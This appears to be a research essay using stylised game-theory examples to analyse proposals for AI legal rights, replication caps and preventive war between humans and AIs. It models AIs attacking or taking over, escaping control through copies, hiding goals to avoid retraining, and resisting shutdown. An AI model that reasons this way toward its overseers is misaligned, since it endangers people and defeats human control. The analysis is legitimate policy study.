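Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by making the same choice as the other. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should attack once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while humans could still take everything the AIs produce. Giving up that income would credibly signal that humans intend peace.

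Some evidence from human societies links trade to peace. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither example involves a group that can multiply within days, as AI agents could.

Trade also requires humans to have something worth buying. An AI can copy itself, so it won't run out of working time, but it may run out of chips or energy. If chips are scarce, it could pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for work it values more, even if it could do the maintenance better itself. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, so if energy is scarce, a more efficient AI would rather do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong reason to seize the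 energy supply. They also accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing left to offer.

### Copies that make an AI independent

Extensions of the game published in 2025 assume that humans and AIs already depend on each other when the first human-level AI appears. In one version, the AI needs people to run its data centres and the human economy needs the AI. The AI gets 3,000 if it successfully launches a surprise attack, and humans get 2,000 if they do. Peace gives each side 4,000, and if both attack, each gets 500. Humans should attack only if they think an AI attack is more than 80% likely, and the AI only if it thinks a human attack is more than 67% likely. With weaker ties, the AI gains more from a surprise attack than from peace, and the game again ends in conflict.

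Another version replaces humanity with the company that built the AI. At first, the AI depends on the company's chips and engineers, so defeating the company would bring it 1,500, compared with 4,000 from peace. Later, the AI runs on many systems and has other partners, so defeating the company would bring it 5,000, and attacking becomes its best choice whatever the company does.

The numbers are again invented, but they illustrate how copying could undo a peace based on dependence. An AI with copies running in several countries has less to fear from losing one data centre. A rule restricting copies to approved computers could therefore help preserve peace, even if it allowed many copies.

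### When one side is growing

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. They think this could be realistic for the first human-level AI, even if it has millions of copies, because copies that share goals and can coordinate behave like a single decision-maker.

The article argues against giving AIs a right to reproduce, because AIs that could copy themselves without oversight might soon outnumber humans many times over. If the copies coordinated easily, contract and property rights might no longer give them enough reason to stay peaceful. The article discusses growing AI power at length but does not model how the number of copies affects that power.

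The rights that Salib and Goldstein do support would make copying easier to afford. An AI that can earn money and sign contracts can rent the chips it needs to run more copies.

Two sides that know their chances of winning a war should normally be able to avoid it. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would be better off splitting the resources equally instead.

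The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such a deal can fail when one side is getting stronger. Once that side could gain more by fighting, it has no reason to keep its promise, so the other side may attack while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this inability to make binding promises can cause war when power shifts far and fast enough.

A simple example shows how copying could create this problem. Let p0 be the AIs' chance of winning a conflict this year and p1 their chance from next year on. Let d be the share of all value that a conflict destroys, and D the yearly discount factor. The same amount of value arrives every year, and all present and future value adds up to 1.

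- If humans fight now, they win with probability 1 − p0, and the winner gets what is left. They can expect (1 − p0)(1 − d).
- If they wait, the AIs can expect p1(1 − d) from fighting next year, so humans must leave them at least that much. Today, that is worth D × p1(1 − d), so humans can keep at most 1 − D × p1(1 − d).

Humans prefer conflict now if

(1 − p0)(1 − d) > 1 − D × p1(1 − d)

Dividing by 1 − d and rearranging gives

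D × p1 − p0 > d/(1 − d)

With D = 0.9, d = 0.2 and p0 = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.25. Fighting now brings humans 72% of all value.

| AIs' chance of winning next year | D × p1 − p0 | Most that humans can keep by waiting | Humans' better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 85.6% | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 78.4% | Peace |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 71.2% | Conflict |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 56.8% | Conflict |

Peace holds after a rise to 0.3 but not to 0.6. In the last row, the AIs would promise to take no more than 20% of all value, since fighting now would bring them only 8%. Humans would keep 80%, so both sides would be better off. But next year the AIs could expect 48% from fighting, and nobody could make them keep the promise.

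This is an illustration, and it relies on strong assumptions:

- **Power follows numbers.** The AIs' chance of winning rises because they make more copies. In practice, a million agents that can't act outside their data centres may add little, while one better model may add a lot.
- Both sides know the odds, and each acts as a single player.
- One fight settles everything, and it destroys the same share whoever wins.
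- Humans treat a 10% risk of losing everything like a certain loss of 10%. If losing could mean extinction, they would probably be more reluctant to fight.

### Would limits on copying slow the shift?

Suppose the AIs' chance of winning is n/(n + m), where n is the number of agents and m is the number at which the odds would be even. If the chance is 0.1 today, raising it to 0.6 takes 13.5 times as many agents. The table compares one-time increases with growth that continues every year.

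| Growth in the number of agents | When the AIs' threat to fight is worth most today | Most that humans can keep by waiting | Humans' better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, once | Next year | 74.3% | Peace |
| 6.9-fold, once | Next year | 68.8% | Conflict |
| 50% every year | In eight years | 74.5% | Peace |
| Doubling every year | In six years | 62.7% | Conflict |

If recent trends continued, the hardware limit on the number of agents would rise 6.9-fold in a year. On these assumptions, one year of unrestricted copying would be enough to make humans prefer conflict.

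Doubling each year is much safer in the first year, when it raises the AIs' chance of winning to only 18%, but after six years that chance is 88%, so humans who foresee this do better to fight now. Slowing growth to 50% a year would remove this reason to attack, but slowing it to 60% would not. A fixed ceiling on the number of agents would be simpler. If it were no more than about 5.7 times the present number, humans would have no reason to attack, however quickly the agents reached it.

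So limits on copying could keep the peace in this example, but only if the AIs can't gain power in other ways, such as through smarter models, robots or weapons. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. A limit in one country would also achieve little if the same agents could multiply in another.

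Increasing the losses from war could achieve the same result. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract and property rights avoid the danger of preventive war because trade makes both sides richer. In the example, the share d includes the gains from trade that a war would end. If d were 31% instead of 20%, humans would keep the peace even if the AIs' chance of winning rose from 0.1 to 0.6. At 45%, humans would not attack however far that chance rose. Trade therefore protects the peace only if war would destroy enough of the gains from trade. This protection could also weaken over time, because AIs would lose less by ending trade as human work became less useful to them.

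Salib and Goldstein also suggest investing in defence. An off-switch for AIs could help even if it worked only some of the time, because it would reduce their chance of winning. A system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency could also help, because it would hurt the AIs more than it hurt people, though it would be dangerous if it went off by accident.

### A replication right that agents can lose

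Once AIs have something to lose, penalties can deter them. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein want to attach duties to AI rights. A court could fine an AI that owns property or ban it from some kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose the right to practise. A state could use a replication right in the same way, letting agents make a limited number of copies as long as they follow the rules.

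In the earlier example of an economy capped at 625 agents, a permit to run one agent is worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing it for good from next year costs 9. Suppose an agent could gain 1 by running an unauthorised copy for a year, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing all its permits.

| Permits held | Gain from cheating for a year | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
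| 0 | 1 | 0 | Cheat |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Cheat |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | Comply |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | Comply |

Agents with many permits have a strong reason to comply, but agents without any have no reason to. A state that relied on this incentive would have to give permits to every agent it wanted to deter.

The state would also have to give the permits away or sell them below the market price. An agent that pays the full market price makes no profit from a permit, so it loses nothing when the state takes the permit away. The threat of losing a permit would also fail if copying were unrestricted, because an extra agent would then earn only its running cost, and the right to make one would be worth nothing to an agent that wanted money.

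Some agents may not want copies, and money or computing time would be a better reward for them. An agent might also escape the penalty by returning under a new identity, so the state would have to take the right to copy away from the agent's whole lineage or from the person responsible for it.

The size of the penalty is another problem. Salib and Goldstein argue that penalties should reflect how much a violation helps an AI become impossible to control, even if no harm has occurred yet. The maker of an unauthorised copy could therefore face a heavy penalty even if the copy had done nothing wrong. But Salib and Goldstein warn that excessive penalties would make productive trade impossible for AIs and so remove their reason to cooperate.

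The reward could also undermine the peace it is meant to protect. If each agent could make one copy for every year of good behaviour, the number of agents would double every year, which leads to conflict in the example. A state could avoid this by capping the total number of permits, or by rewarding agents with something other than copies.

One of the 2025 games includes a similar policy. The state gives the AI more computing power in stages as long as it complies, and keeps it dependent on people for maintenance. The AI makes itself useful and hard to remove. If both sides do this, each gets 4,800, more than from any other combination. But if both attack, each gets 500, and that is also an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing course alone.

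### Would limits make agents rebel?

Agents that want more copies lose something when a state limits copying, but they have a reason to fight only if they expect conflict to leave them better off than the limit does. If their chance of winning is 0.1, they can expect 8% of all value from a conflict, so they do better under any limit that leaves them more than that. If their chance is 0.6, they can expect 48%, and the limit has to leave them more than 48%. A limit introduced early, while their chance of winning is low, can therefore keep the peace on much better terms for humans than one introduced late.

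Reducing an existing population is harder. Suppose the AIs have a 0.6 chance of winning, and humans ask them to shut down enough copies to lower that chance to 0.1 next year. Humans could then expect 72% from fighting, so the AIs could count on keeping at most 28%. Even if humans gave them everything produced this year, complying would be worth at most 35.2% to them today, less than the 48% they can expect from fighting now. The AIs would have the same reason to attack that humans have when the number of agents is growing.

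Smaller reductions might work. If the AIs' chance of winning started at 0.4, they could still do better by complying. But they would need to believe that humans wouldn't demand another reduction once the AIs were weaker.

A tight limit could also reduce what both sides gain from peace. The cap of 625 agents cut the amount left after running costs by a quarter. If a similar limit reduced the value of trade in Salib and Goldstein's game from 6,000 to 4,500 for each side, each would gain more from a surprise attack, worth 5,000, than from peace. If a loose limit reduced the value of trade by only 4%, to 5,760, peace would still be an equilibrium, but each side would attack once it thought the other was more than 43% likely to attack, rather than 50%.

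AIs may also doubt that humans will keep their promises. A new government could lower the cap or tax away what agents earn, and agents without votes could do little about it. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become meaningless, because that would destroy the gains from doing business with them. This is a fair reply while states benefit from the agents' work, but it is weaker if a state can seize the agents' property and run obedient copies of the same model.

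Backups might reduce some of the tension, because a shutdown need not be permanent if a stored copy exists. Shutdown tests by Palisade Research offer weak evidence that models may be less likely to resist a shutdown that isn't permanent. A rule could limit how many copies of an agent can run at once but let an independent organisation keep a backup of each agent. That organisation would need very good security, because anyone who stole the backups could run them.

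### Would people keep dealing with agents?

Peace through trade also requires people to gain from dealing with AIs. Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, sets out when relying on today's generative AI makes sense:

value of the information − cost of using the system − liability left with people > 0

The last term is the expected cost of mistakes that the system's users bear. Codreanu discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which a lawyer relied on false information from a chatbot. The chatbot seemed cooperative, but only the lawyer could face sanctions.

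Suppose an agent's advice is worth $100 to a user and takes $20 worth of time to obtain and check. If there is a 1% chance of a mistake that costs the user $10,000, the user loses $20 on average by relying on the agent. If the company that supplies the agent has to pay half the cost of such a mistake, the user gains $30 on average. Codreanu wants institutions to share out such risks, keep records that nobody can alter, name the people accountable for decisions and provide ways to correct mistakes.

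Copying makes it harder to ensure that victims are compensated, because a company that could pay for one mistake might go bankrupt if 10,000 copies all made the same mistake in one week. Limiting the number of copies, or requiring a bond for each, would make victims more likely to be paid.

The inequality is untested, and in Codreanu's model the AI has no goals of its own. It can help explain when people would want to work with agents, but not whether powerful agents would keep the peace.

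### The argument over AI freedom

Barnett's 2024 proposal to give AIs legal freedoms is similar to Salib and Goldstein's. An agent that expects its developer to retrain it if it reveals unwanted goals has a reason to hide them, and perhaps to escape. If it could earn money and pursue those goals legally, it would have less to fear from being honest.

The two proposals differ most on copying. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI agents rights to reproduce, to improve themselves, or to have broad privacy. Barnett could accept a cap on copies, but thinks that secure property rights and rising prices might limit copying without one.

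Property rights protect people only while someone can enforce them, so they might not prevent the loss of human wealth and power that his critics fear. In the shifting-power example, AIs with a 0.6 chance of winning a conflict could expect to get 48% of all value from it. If humans legally owned 90%, leaving the AIs with 10%, the AIs would gain by overturning the law.

Salib and Goldstein consider a similar objection, that AIs could use their rights to gather resources until they were strong enough to defeat humans with few losses. They reply that AIs with moderate power would attack immediately if they had no rights, so granting rights would at worst delay the conflict. But Salib and Goldstein concede that the delay could hurt humans, who might have won the earlier fight but would have no chance in the later one.

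They worry less about weaker AIs, which humans can control with or without granting them rights. They argue that if some extra money would make an AI a serious threat, it probably wasn't weak to begin with, since it could also have gained resources by persuading people or copying itself across the internet. This argument is less convincing if an AI's power depends on how many copies of it exist. One agent may be easy to control while a million copies of it are not, and an agent with the right to earn money could pay for those copies.

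The critics therefore have a strong case against granting AI agents contract and property rights while allowing unlimited copying, but a weaker one if the number of running copies is capped early. The cap would limit how far power could shift, and the rights would give agents something to lose if they exceeded it.
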